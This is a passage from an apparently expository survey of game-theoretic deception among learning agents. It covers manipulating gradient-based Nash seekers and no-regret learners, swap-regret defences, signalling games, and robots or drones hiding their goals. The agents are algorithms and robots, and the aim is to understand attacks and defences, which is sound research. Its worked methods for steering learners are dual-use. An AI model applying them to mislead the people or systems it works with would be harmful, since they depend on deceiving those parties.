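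The duopoly is unusual in that firm 2's profit keeps growing all the way to the limit. In another of the paper's games, two players each try to minimise a cost:

J₁ = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 2.5x₂² + 4x₁ + 2x₂

J₂ = 3.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² + x₁ + 6x₂

Both players choose −1 at the Nash equilibrium, where player 2's cost is 0.5. If player 2 deceives player 1, there is a stable equilibrium for any weight δ between −7 and 5/3. As δ rises from zero, player 2's cost falls to −4.83 at δ = 5/9, then rises without limit as δ approaches 5/3.

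Suppose player 2 sets a target cost of −6. Its actual cost is above the target at every weight, so the integrator keeps increasing δ. Once δ passes 5/9, player 2's cost starts to rise, which makes the integrator increase δ faster. When δ passes 5/3, the equilibrium becomes unstable and the players' actions diverge, leaving player 2 far worse off than if it had been honest.

An attainable target can fail in the same way. For example, the cost is −2 at both δ = 0.20 and δ = 0.77. The integrator settles at 0.20, but if δ overshoots 0.77, the cost is above target again and δ climbs towards 5/3. The safe margin narrows as the target cost gets lower. The thresholds below follow from the cost formulas if δ changes slowly enough for the players' actions to keep up.

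| Player 2's target cost | δ settles at | δ runs away if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| −4 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| −4.8 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| −6 | nowhere | always runs away |

The deceiver can't calculate these thresholds, because it doesn't know the cost formulas either. It could protect itself by stopping whenever a larger δ makes its cost worse, but the plain integrator has no such rule. Still, a victim can't count on the deception failing, because a deceiver with a modest target never gets near these thresholds.

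### Games in which deception changes nothing

Some games are immune to this kind of deception. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of games that differ in one number, c. In both, player 1 is the victim and wants to minimise

J₁ = (3x₁ + x₂)²/6 + 7x₁ + cx₂

The slope of this cost is 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 with respect to player 1's action and (3x₁ + x₂)/3 + c with respect to player 2's. A deceived player 1 stops where the first slope plus δ times the second is zero.

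When c is 4/3, the first slope is zero where 3x₁ + x₂ = −7 and the second where 3x₁ + x₂ = −4. These lines are parallel, so deception shifts player 1's reaction curve sideways instead of rotating it. At δ = 1, player 1 settles where 3x₁ + x₂ = −6.25, and the equilibrium (x₁, x₂) moves from (−2.2, −0.4) to (−1.9, −0.55).

When c is 7/3, the second slope is one third of the first everywhere, so player 1's estimate is 1 + δ/3 times the true slope. The estimate is zero at the same point as the true slope, so player 1 still finds its true best response. Raising c by 1 only adds x₂ to player 1's cost. Player 1 can't change x₂, so its best response stays the same, and so does the Nash equilibrium.

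When c = 7/3, player 1's cost depends on the two actions only through the combination 3x₁ + x₂. Similarly, suppose two heaters share a room and the first heater's cost depends only on the temperature. When the second heater copies the first one's experiments, the room warms more than it would with the first heater alone. But the best temperature does not change, and the first heater still finds it.

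Immunity of this kind has several weaknesses.

- It needs an exact match between the numbers in the victim's cost function. Tang and colleagues show that the duopoly can't be made immune, whatever the strength of buyers' preference for firm 1.
- It protects the equilibrium but not the learning. With a weight below −3, the factor 1 + δ/3 is negative, so player 1 would move away from its best response.
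- In a game with more players, an immune player can still suffer if someone else is deceived and changes its action. The whole game is immune only if every player is.

Even so, the example suggests a defence in which whoever sets the rules could pay or charge the victim an amount that depends only on the other player's action. The payment wouldn't change anyone's honest best response, but it could remove the deceiver's influence. But to set the right amount, the rule-maker would have to know the victim's cost function, which even the victim doesn't know in these models.

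The two games also give little evidence about who would benefit from deception. Player 2's cost is −4.5 whenever it plays a best response, so it would have no reason to deceive player 1 in either version.

### Whether random experiments protect the victim

A victim might hope to protect itself by experimenting with random changes to its action instead of a regular wave. In *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs*, each player generates a random signal η that fluctuates around zero and adds a·f(η) to its action, where f is a function that transforms the signal and a scales the result. In the simulation, the victim's f clips the signal to between −1 and 1.

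To deceive this player, a rival needs to know

- the height a,
- the function f, and
- the value of η at each moment, as the victim uses it.

The first two are fixed, but the third keeps changing, so the rival needs what the paper calls a sensing link to the victim. The paper leaves open how a deceiver would get one.

A market with public prices might provide the link. The deceiver needs only the product a·f(η), which is the fast-moving part of the victim's price, and not a, f or η separately. If the base price changes slowly, the deceiver can subtract a recent average from the current price and use what remains.

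The deceiver would have to copy the signal quickly, though. In the simulation, the correlation between the victim's signal and its own earlier value drops to 37% after 0.0005 units of time, and to less than 1% after 0.0025. A deceiver with the shorter delay could compensate by roughly tripling δ. With the longer delay, its copy would be almost unrelated to the victim's current experiment. Random exploration therefore protects a victim whose experiments are private or change faster than its rivals can react, but gives little protection otherwise.

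The guarantee for the deceiver is also weaker than with regular waves. The paper proves that play approaches the deceptive equilibrium and stays close to it for a long time, with a probability that approaches 1 as the random signals fluctuate faster. It also derives a range of weights guaranteed to be safe. In the simulated game, which has the same cost functions as the example with the runaway targets, this range extends only to 1/3. The simulated deceiver needed a weight of 0.1989 to reach its target, which is below that limit.

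Random signals have one advantage unrelated to security, which is that each player can choose its own without consulting the others. The signals only have to be independent, whereas regular waves must all have different frequencies, which takes some coordination.

### Agents that cannot move freely

So far, every agent could change its own action freely. The September 2026 extension by Abdelgalil and colleagues covers agents that can't, such as a wheeled robot, which is unable to slide sideways.

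For example, two robots might be pushing the same crate. The victim can push it only north or south. It pushes slightly north, checks whether the crate's new position is better, and continues if so. The deceiver can push only east or west, but it has access to the victim's control signal. Whenever the victim pushes north, the deceiver pushes east by a proportional amount. The crate moves north-east, and the victim treats the whole change as the result of its own push. The victim stops when moving north-east no longer helps, even if moving due north or south still would.

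Abdelgalil and colleagues describe this as tilting the victim's directions while leaving the deceiver's own unchanged, so the deceiver still learns correctly. They prove that when the tilt is small, a stable equilibrium survives and moves smoothly as the tilt increases. To a first approximation, the size of the shift depends on how much the deceiver's movements affect the victim's payoff at the honest equilibrium. If they have no effect there, a small tilt barely moves the equilibrium.

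The paper uses wheeled robots only as motivation. In one of its worked examples, two agents divide a resource into three shares. The first can move resources only between shares 1 and 3, and the second only between shares 2 and 3. For one choice of payoffs, the agents want the following divisions.

| | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's ideal | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Second agent's ideal | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
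| Result of honest learning | 2/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |

Now suppose the first agent deceives the second with a weight of 1. Whenever the second agent tries a larger share 2, the first raises share 1 by the same amount. The second agent wants a larger share 1, so it takes the trial as a success and raises share 2. Meanwhile, the first agent keeps lowering share 1 to the level it prefers. The shares settle exactly at the first agent's ideal. Share 2 is then four times as large as the second agent wants, but the second agent sees no possible improvement in any combined trial.

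If both agents had wanted an equal division from the start, deception would have had no effect at any weight, because honest learning would already have produced one.

The results also cover longer chains, in which one agent deceives a second that deceives a third, as long as no chain leads back to its start. Mutual deception is harder. Suppose the victim with the crate also starts copying the deceiver's pushes. If the two weights multiply to 1, both robots' experiments move the crate along the same diagonal line, so neither can learn what would happen if the crate left that line.

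## A player who knows its opponent's learning algorithm

The rival had to know how a firm learning its best price was experimenting at that moment in order to deceive it. An opponent that knows only what kind of learning algorithm it faces, called the optimizer, can also mislead the learner by planning its actions over many rounds. In each round, both players act at the same time, and then the learner sees the optimizer's action. The optimizer knows both players' payoffs and the learner's algorithm, while the learner relies only on past rounds. The learner doesn't need to experiment, so it has no exploration signal to hide.

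### How the learner chooses

Regret compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by repeating its best single action throughout:

regret = max over b of Σ u(aₜ, b) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the optimizer's and the learner's actions in round t, and u is the learner's payoff. With a no-regret algorithm, regret per round goes to zero as the game gets longer. The regret calculation holds the optimizer's actions fixed, although the optimizer may have chosen them because of how the learner would react.

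Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret algorithm. It keeps a score for each action, which is the total payoff that action would have earned so far. It then picks actions at random with these probabilities:

probability of b = e^(η × score of b) ÷ the sum of e^(η × score) over all actions

The step size η sets how strongly the learner favours actions with higher scores. If η is 0.1, the learner is 2.7 times as likely to choose one action over another when its score is 10 points higher, and 148 times as likely when its score is 50 points higher.

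Multiplicative weights is a mean-based algorithm, which means it almost always plays the action with the best record. Formally, if one action's score trails another's by more than γT at any point in a game of T rounds, the algorithm plays the trailing action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Deng and colleagues list several other popular mean-based algorithms, including one for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took.

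### What the optimizer can always get

An optimizer facing any no-regret learner can secure roughly its Stackelberg value. In the depot example, suppose the leader arrives late on 55% of days. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.55 at the south door and 0.45 at the north door, so each day at the north door adds 0.1 to its regret. If its regret after 10,000 days is 60, it has gone north on at most 600 of them, and the leader's average payoff is at least 3.33. A leader that is late on closer to 50% of days can get closer to 3.5, but the follower then loses less by going north and may take longer to learn.

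The proof requires that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that for each action, anything the learner could play instead would do worse in at least one case.

### Building a record and then using it up

Deng and colleagues use the following game to show that an optimizer can sometimes get much more. (In their version, the 0.1 is a number that shrinks as the game gets longer.)

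| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | optimizer 0, learner 0.1 | optimizer −2, learner −1 | optimizer −2, learner 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | optimizer 0, learner −1 | optimizer −2, learner 1 | optimizer 2, learner 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Bottom plays Mid. If the optimizer commits to a fixed mix of actions, Right is a best response for the learner only when the optimizer plays Bottom at most half the time. The optimizer then averages zero at best, so its Stackelberg value is zero.

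Suppose the optimizer instead plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table gives the scores and the resulting probabilities for a learner using multiplicative weights with η = 0.1.

| Rounds played | Left's score | Mid's score | Right's score | Chance of Left | Chance of Mid | Chance of Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | −100 | 0 | 73% | 0% | 27% |
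| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 600 | −50 | −400 | 0 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| 900 | −350 | −100 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

During the first 500 rounds, the learner settles on Left, which is its best response to Top. The optimizer earns almost nothing in this phase, but Mid's cumulative payoff for the learner falls very low.

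When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left starts losing a point per round. But Left has a 50-point lead, so the learner keeps playing it for about 50 more rounds.

After that, Right has the best score. Mid would now earn the learner a point in every round, but its score fell by 500 while the optimizer was playing Top, so it catches up only as the game ends. The learner therefore plays Right for most of the last 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 points each time.

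Against a learner that always plays the action with the highest score, the optimizer would earn 900, or 0.9 per round. Against multiplicative weights it earns about 730, because the learner takes a while to settle on Left. The learner ends with about −5. Playing any single action in every round would have earned it no more than zero, so its regret is only about 5, which is within the algorithm's guarantee. A learner that knew the schedule could have earned 550.

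The optimizer can't simply repeat the plan. It would need 4,500 rounds of Top to bring Left's score back to zero, and it would lose 2 in nearly all of them while the learner kept playing Right. The plan works only if the optimizer knows roughly how long the game will last.

An optimizer can exploit a learner with a shorter memory by repeating the same plan. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) examines online gradient descent, which shifts its probabilities slightly after each round towards the actions that have just earned high payoffs. In a game where each player has three actions, the optimizer plays one action until the learner has moved entirely to its best response, then switches to an action that makes that response the learner's worst. The learner moves again, the optimizer switches again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The optimizer's gain over the Stackelberg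 value grows in proportion to the length of the game.

### Swap regret as a defence

In the last 450 rounds, the learner would have gained a point each time by playing Mid instead of Right. Ordinary regret misses this because it considers only playing Mid in every round, including those in which the optimizer played Top. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action:

swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

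where π is a rule such as "replace every Right with Mid and leave the rest alone". For the learner that always follows the highest score, swap regret in the example is 450.

Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value by a lasting margin if the learner's average swap regret goes to zero. Low swap regret means that each action the learner plays must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner plays it. The optimizer could therefore have earned about as much in those rounds by openly committing to that average, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.

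Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the original algorithm for each of its actions, and each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner is likely to play that action. The copy for Right would give little weight to the early rounds, when the learner rarely played Right, and would soon find that Mid does better.

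This protection makes learning slower. With N actions, the standard bound on swap regret is about √N times the bound on ordinary regret, so a learner with 100 actions may need about 100 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* adds that the optimizer's payoff can approach the Stackelberg value very slowly even as swap regret vanishes. A learner in a short game may therefore get little protection.

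Learners with only two actions don't need a special method to keep swap regret low, because low regret already ensures it. They can replace either action with the other, or exchange the two, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the two single replacements. The same ceiling holds in constant-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses.

Outside these cases, low swap regret is the only complete defence. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an algorithm can suffer swap regret R, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the whole game. The optimizer's payoff in this game is half of what the learner would have gained from the best swap. A learner that best-responds to a commitment has nothing to gain from swapping, so the optimizer's Stackelberg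 value is at most zero.

In games without budgets, a learner can achieve low swap regret by making calibrated forecasts and best-responding to them. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that when players have budgets, as advertisers in online auctions do, calibration still prevents manipulation but no longer guarantees low regret, so the learner needs a different method for each goal.

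### Buyers with private values

The defence must also change when the learner has a private type. Mansour and colleagues give an example in which a seller sets a price of 0 or 1 and a buyer decides whether to buy before seeing it. The item is worth 1/2 to the buyer in half of all rounds and 1/4 in the others, and only the buyer knows which. A seller that commits to a mix of prices earns at most 1/4 per round on average. It can earn this much, for instance, by charging 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, a mix that both types of buyer accept.

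The buyer learns separately for each type. Suppose the seller gives the item away for 500 rounds and then charges 1 per round for the next 500. The high type gains 1/2 in each free round and loses 1/2 in each paid round, so its total score for buying stays positive until the end. The low type gains 1/4 in each free round and loses 3/4 in each paid round, so its total falls to zero after about 167 paid rounds and it stops buying.

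The seller expects to earn about 333 in total, compared with 250 from commitment. The paper gives 375, but by its own payoff formula the low type stops buying after two-thirds of the game, not three-quarters. Each type pays an average price equal to its full value over the rounds in which it buys, so the seller in effect charges the two types different prices without being able to tell them apart.

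The buyer is still open to manipulation even though each type has only two actions and low swap regret on its own. In the last 333 rounds, the low type refuses and the price is always 1, so the high type would do better to refuse whenever the low type does. The high type's mistake is visible only when the types are considered together, because its own record mixes those rounds with the free ones, and buying looks acceptable on average.

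Mansour and colleagues therefore apply swap regret to complete plans that specify what every type would do. They call this polytope swap regret, and a learner that keeps it low limits the optimizer to its Stackelberg value. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of types. With two actions and 20 types there are more than a million plans, and the general algorithm has to track them all.

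Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) proved in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that a learner is safe from manipulation exactly when its "profile swap regret" is low. This measure is easier to keep low than polytope swap regret, and they gave an efficient algorithm that does so. The result assumes that the learner can see the optimizer's actions. If it can see only the utility that each of its own actions would have given, it needs low polytope swap regret.

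### Several learners at once

*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows with small counterexamples that an optimizer facing more than one learner can lose even the basic guarantee. In one example, two learners each choose between two actions, and each earns 1 if their actions match. The optimizer has only one action. It gets 0 when the learners match and 1 or −1 when they don't, depending on which learner chose which action.

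If the learners play a Nash equilibrium between themselves, the optimizer averages at least 0. But they can also repeat a three-round cycle in which they match twice and then mismatch in the way that gives the optimizer −1, so it averages −1/3. Neither learner has any regret, because each gets 2/3 per round and no fixed action would have done better. The optimizer can guarantee only the value of its best commitment when the learners may correlate their play in this way.

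*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) points out that such links can arise even when the learners' algorithms share no source of randomness. They can also arise when every learner has low swap regret, because swap regret is measured for each learner separately.

### How hard the best plan is to find

The two-phase plan is easy to describe, but finding the best plan for an arbitrary game is harder. Deng and colleagues reduced the problem to steering the learner's scores along a path, since a mean-based learner's choices depend only on those scores. They left open how to compute the best path.

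*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) solves the problem for zero-sum games, where the players' payoffs sum to zero. Against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, the optimizer's best plan is to repeat a single strategy, which an efficient algorithm can find. The gain is small, though: with three actions and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the optimizer gets at most 11 points more than its ordinary equilibrium payoff, however long the game lasts.

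For other games, they proved the first hardness result. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan arbitrarily close to the best one. But the result concerned a learner that always plays the action with the best record, which is not a no-regret algorithm, and the proven shortfall from the best plan was a single round's payoff.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) removed both limitations. It showed that any efficient optimizer playing against multiplicative weights must fall short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round in some games. Finding a near-optimal plan in those games would mean solving a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

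*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) extended this result to a wide class of mean-based learners, even if the optimizer may randomise in every round. Its games resemble the two-phase example repeated many times. The optimizer first "activates" a point in a network, which raises the score of one of the learner's actions, and then "harvests" it, earning a payoff in each round until the score has fallen back. If it activates two connected points, the learner switches to an action that gives the optimizer no payoff. The best plan therefore depends on finding a large set of points with no connections between them, and even a rough approximation is hard to compute.

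This hardness gives victims little protection, because an optimizer can do harm without a near-optimal plan. The plan in the three-action game requires no computation, and the Stackelberg value is easy to compute when the optimizer knows both players' payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis stress that their result is about the worst case. The hard games are artificial, they get bigger as the number of rounds grows, and their payoffs must be exact. It is still unknown whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem easy.

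The hardness also does not extend to several settings where learning algorithms are in use. Efficient manipulation strategies exist for certain auctions and contracts, and for a sender deciding what information to reveal. In one auction model from 2018, the seller can take nearly all the value of the trade from a mean-based buyer.

Keeping payoffs private probably hinders an optimizer more than computational hardness does. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, work from 2023 found games in which an optimizer that doesn't know a mean-based learner's payoffs needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg strategy. It needs far fewer against a learner with no swap regret, so this defence against manipulation can make it easier for the optimizer to work out how the learner will respond.

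An optimizer may also be unsure which algorithm it faces. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer that uses advice about the learner's algorithm to approximate its Stackelberg strategy. An optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value in the three-action game if it knows only that the learner is mean-based, because the same schedule works against every mean-based algorithm.

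### Whether this is deception

The learner's scores are accurate throughout the three-action game, but the learner errs by treating them as a forecast. After 800 rounds, the optimizer has played Top 500 times and Bottom 300 times. If the optimizer chose its next action at random in those proportions, Right would be the learner's best response, with an expected payoff of 0 compared with −0.25 for Mid. But the optimizer will play Bottom in every remaining round, so Mid would earn 1 each time.

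This is deception by Ward and colleagues' behavioural test. The learner acts as though the past mix will continue, and would play Mid if it knew otherwise. The optimizer intends the learner to act this way, since it plays Top for 500 rounds only to give Mid a bad record, and would skip that phase if the record were already bad. The optimizer also doesn't believe that the mix will continue.

One objection is that multiplicative weights makes no forecast and guarantees only low regret, which it achieves. The optimizer could publish its schedule in advance and the learner would play exactly as before, because its algorithm takes only past payoffs as input. On this view, the optimizer is exploiting a badly chosen algorithm rather than deceiving the learner. But the behavioural test depends only on how the learner acts. Secrecy matters mainly because the engineers who run the learner could read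 a published schedule and replace the algorithm.

The learner can tell from its own records that something is wrong, which the pricing firm could not do from its records. If a learner that always follows the highest score sorts its records by action, it will find that the optimizer played Bottom in all 450 rounds in which the learner played Right.

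## Robots that hide their goals from opponents who update their beliefs

The learner in the three-action game went wrong because it assumed its opponent would keep acting as it had before. A more careful victim would consider why its opponent acts as it does. If a robot might be heading for either of two doors, the victim can assign a probability to each door and update both as the robot moves, allowing for the chance that the robot is trying to mislead it. A robot can still deceive such a victim, but usually only briefly.

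### Signals and beliefs

In a signalling game, one player has a private type and takes an action that the other player can see. The other player revises its belief about the type and then responds.

For example, a security robot guards a warehouse and is either fast or slow. An intruder watches the robot sprint or crawl on its patrol, then breaks in or stays away. By breaking in, the intruder gains 2 if the robot is slow and loses 3 if it is fast. Either way, the robot loses 5 from a break-in. A fast robot also loses 1 by sprinting and a slow robot loses 3, but neither loses anything by crawling.

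Suppose the intruder knows that 60% of these robots are fast. In one equilibrium, both fast and slow robots sprint. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types act alike. The intruder learns nothing from a sprint, so it still believes there is a 60% chance that the robot is fast. Its average payoff from breaking in would be 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1, so it stays away. A slow robot loses 3 by sprinting but avoids a loss of 5.

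If sprinting reduces a slow robot's utility by 6, the robot does better to crawl and accept the break-in. In this separating equilibrium, only fast robots sprint, so the intruder can tell the types apart.

There is also a middle case. Suppose sprinting costs a slow robot 3 again, but only 30% of robots are fast. If every robot sprinted, the intruder would gain 0.5 on average by breaking in, so sprinting would no longer protect anyone. In equilibrium, slow robots sprint about 64% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the intruder's belief after it sees a sprint:

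probability that the robot is fast = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64) ≈ 0.4

The numerator is the chance that a robot is fast and sprints, and the denominator is the chance that any robot sprints. When the intruder believes there is a 40% chance that a sprinting robot is fast, it expects to break even by breaking in. It breaks in after 40% of sprints, which leaves a slow robot equally well off sprinting or crawling. As with false traffic reports, sprinting stops deterring the intruder if slow robots do it too often.

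All three outcomes are perfect Bayesian equilibria, meaning that each player's action is the best one given its beliefs at every point in the game, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Bayes' rule does not apply to actions that never happen, so when every robot sprints, it gives no belief about a robot that crawls. That equilibrium holds only if the intruder would assume that a crawling robot is probably slow.

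### What limits a lie

Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, study a signalling game in which the private information is a number instead of one of two types. In one of their applications, an attacker sends false satellite signals to a drone. The drone's true position θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The attacker knows θ and reports a position r, and the drone acts on its own estimate a. Both want to keep their costs low:

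attacker's cost = (a − θ − b)² + k(r − θ)²

drone's cost = (a − θ)²

Here b is the conflict of interest, meaning how far the attacker wants to shift the drone's estimate, and k is the penalty for lying. The drone has both values.

When θ is low enough, the attacker exaggerates but doesn't deceive the drone, because the drone knows how much an attacker at each position would exaggerate and can work back from the report to the truth. The attacker still has to exaggerate and accept the penalty for lying, because the drone would read an honest report as an exaggerated one and guess too low.

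This breaks down for higher positions, where the attacker would need to report a number above 1, the highest position possible. The drone can work out the exact position only below a cut-off of at most

1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

With b = 1/8, the cut-off is 0.06 when k is 1/64, 0.31 when k is 0.1, and 0.875 when k is 1. The attacker hides a smaller range of positions when there is a heavier penalty for lying or a smaller conflict of interest. But the cut-off never reaches 1, so some positions near the top always stay hidden.

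Even when the penalty for lying is small, the attacker reveals its rough location because it wants the drone's estimate to be only slightly wrong. When k is 1/64, the attacker reports 1 from every position, but it can word that report one way when θ is below 1/4 and another way when it is above. The drone estimates 1/8 after the first wording and 5/8 after the second. An attacker at exactly 1/4 would like the drone to estimate 3/8, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to use the wrong wording.

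The drone can also gather evidence. In the same example, suppose it runs a check that identifies the correct half of the remaining range 90% of the time. Zhang and Zhu calculate that its expected cost falls from 0.04 to 0.02. Even a perfect check would only reduce it to about 0.009, because the drone would still not know where in that half the true value lies.

### A chase in which every move is a signal

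A robot that hides its destination has to signal with its movements, which take time and energy. In *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang and Zhu (2019) simulate a 40-stage chase between two drones. The evader is heading for a harbour at either Normandy or Calais, and only it knows which. The pursuer wants to be close to the evader at the end so that it can jam the evader's transmissions. The pursuer also has a private type, its manoeuvrability, which is how far it moves for a given effort.

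At each stage, a drone's new position is its old position plus its chosen movement and some random noise. Because of the noise, no single move proves where the evader is going. The pursuer updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which is simplest to follow in terms of odds:

new odds of Normandy = old odds × (chance of the observed move if the target is Normandy ÷ chance of that move if it is Calais)

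Suppose the true target is Calais, but the pursuer starts with odds of 9 to 1 on Normandy. If each observed move is twice as likely for an evader going to Calais as for one going to Normandy, the odds halve with every move. After four moves they are 9 to 16, a 64% probability of Calais. After eight moves, the probability is 97%. The order of the observations doesn't matter, so later evidence can correct an early mistake. A move that is equally likely for either target doesn't change the odds.

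The evader's choice of route follows from its cost at each stage, which in simplified form is

c × (distance to Calais)² + n × (distance to Normandy)² + f × (effort)² − v × (distance to pursuer)²

The weights c, n, f and v set the evader's priorities. Until the final stage, an evader bound for Calais gives the two harbours roughly equal weights to hide its target. The sum of the two squared distances is lowest at the midpoint between the harbours, so the evader first heads there. If it gives Normandy more weight, it heads further towards the wrong harbour. At the final stage, it puts a large weight on Calais and none on Normandy.

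Concealing its target lengthens the evader's route. Waiting longer to turn also increases the effort required, because effort grows with the square of each step's length. Covering 20 units in 20 equal steps takes 20f of effort, while covering them in four equal steps takes 100f. In the simulation, the evader turns towards Calais about halfway through. When Huang and Zhu give ambiguity more weight, the evader conceals its target for longer but finishes further from Calais.

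The game is called linear-quadratic because positions change in proportion to the players' movements and costs depend on squared quantities. With this structure, solving Riccati equations backwards from the last stage gives each player's best movement as a simple function of the current positions. In this game, the equations also include the players' beliefs.

To find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each drone would have to work out how every possible move would change all later beliefs, which is very hard to compute. Instead, each simulated drone plans the rest of the chase as if beliefs will not change, makes one move, updates its belief and plans again. The evader takes an ambiguous route because its cost function rewards one, not because it has worked out how the route will affect the pursuer's beliefs. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*,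 criticise this approach because the deception comes from a hand-made cost function instead of from the advantage of private information.

### Deceivability and the price of deception

Huang and Zhu define the truth-revealing stage as the first stage from which the victim's belief in the true type stays above a threshold, such as 90%, until the end. A victim is deceivable up to a given stage if, whatever its initial belief, the truth-revealing stage has only a small chance of coming earlier, where the user chooses how small.

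They also define a price of deception for the whole group of robots:

(total cost if all types were public + η₀) / (total cost with private types + η₀)

The totals can give some robots more weight than others, and η₀ is a positive constant. A higher price is better, despite the name. Ignoring η₀, a price of 0.8 means private types raised total cost by 25%, and a price above 1 means they lowered it. The measure does not show how the cost is divided among the robots. If both drones have equal weight and the evader gains exactly what the pursuer loses, the price is 1, as it would be without any deception.

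In the simulations, the price sometimes exceeded 1 and barely changed with the pursuer's initial belief or manoeuvrability.

- **Waiting for certainty is expensive.** A pursuer that stayed still until it knew the target always paid more than one that acted on its current belief. Simply following the evader one stage behind was even worse than waiting, unless the truth came out after stage 34.
- **A false initial belief does little lasting harm to a pursuer that learns.** It drifted towards Normandy at first but still ended up near the evader. Misleading such a pursuer in advance slightly raised the evader's own cost, whereas it lowered the evader's cost if the pursuer did not learn.
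- **Learning can help both sides.** If the pursuer initially gave the true target a probability of at least 65%, updating its belief reduced the evader's cost as well as its own.
- **Similar types are hard to tell apart.** With the less manoeuvrable pursuer rated at 0.3, the evader could not identify the pursuer's type within 40 stages if the other type's rating was between 0.26 and 0.36.

The pursuer could also deceive the evader. A less manoeuvrable pursuer did better by pretending to be more manoeuvrable, but the reverse did not help. These results all come from one scenario in which both drones use the planning shortcut, so an evader that anticipated the pursuer's learning might do better.

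### A defender that expects deception

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, find a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for a similar problem. An attacker travels across a map to one of two goals. For each unit of travel time, the defender places one unit of defence at either goal and cannot move them later. The attacker wants as little defence as possible at its true goal. If the defender knew that goal, it would place every unit there, and the total would equal the length of the shortest route.

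Suppose there is a 60% chance that the attacker wants goal 1. In equilibrium, after each step, the defender measures how much closer the attacker is to goal 1 than it has ever been. It divides this progress by the length of the step to get the probability of defending goal 1, and otherwise defends goal 2. The progress on any route to goal 1 adds up to the initial distance, so a detour does not reduce the expected defence there. In one 10 × 10 grid, that distance is 15, and an attacker bound for goal 1 faces an average of 15 units of defence on any route that avoids goal 2.

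An attacker bound for goal 2 can still benefit from deception by starting along a route that also leads to goal 1. Attackers bound for goal 1 start along the same route. At one point, a third of them turn off directly towards goal 1, and the rest continue to a later turning.

The defender's beliefs change as follows:

- Before the first turning, everyone takes the same route, so the probability of goal 1 stays at 60%.
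- Between the turnings, the remaining attackers bound for goal 1 account for 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 of the original total, the same as those bound for goal 2. The probability is 50%, so the defender does equally well by defending either goal.
- After the second turning, only attackers bound for goal 2 remain on the route, and the probability of goal 1 falls to zero.

The attacker keeps the defender uncertain between the turnings but does not convince it of anything false. The defence at the true goal averages 11.4 units over both types, but an attacker bound for goal 2 faces only 6. Attackers bound for goal 1 provide the cover for this and neither gain nor lose by it.

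### When the victim's assumptions are wrong

So far, the victim has known which types are possible, how likely each is, and how each behaves. A real victim may be wrong about any of these.

A wrong initial probability matters least when plenty of evidence will follow. If the pursuer in the drone chase started with a 1% belief in Calais instead of 10%, the odds against Calais would be 11 times higher. If each observed move doubled the odds in favour of Calais, the pursuer would need only three or four more moves to make up the difference.

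In a one-shot game, the victim has no time to correct a false belief. Suppose the warehouse intruder believes that 60% of robots are fast when the true figure is 30%. It stays away after every sprint, so every slow robot can safely bluff. The intruder gives up an average of 0.5 per encounter and never learns that its estimate is wrong, because it never breaks in.

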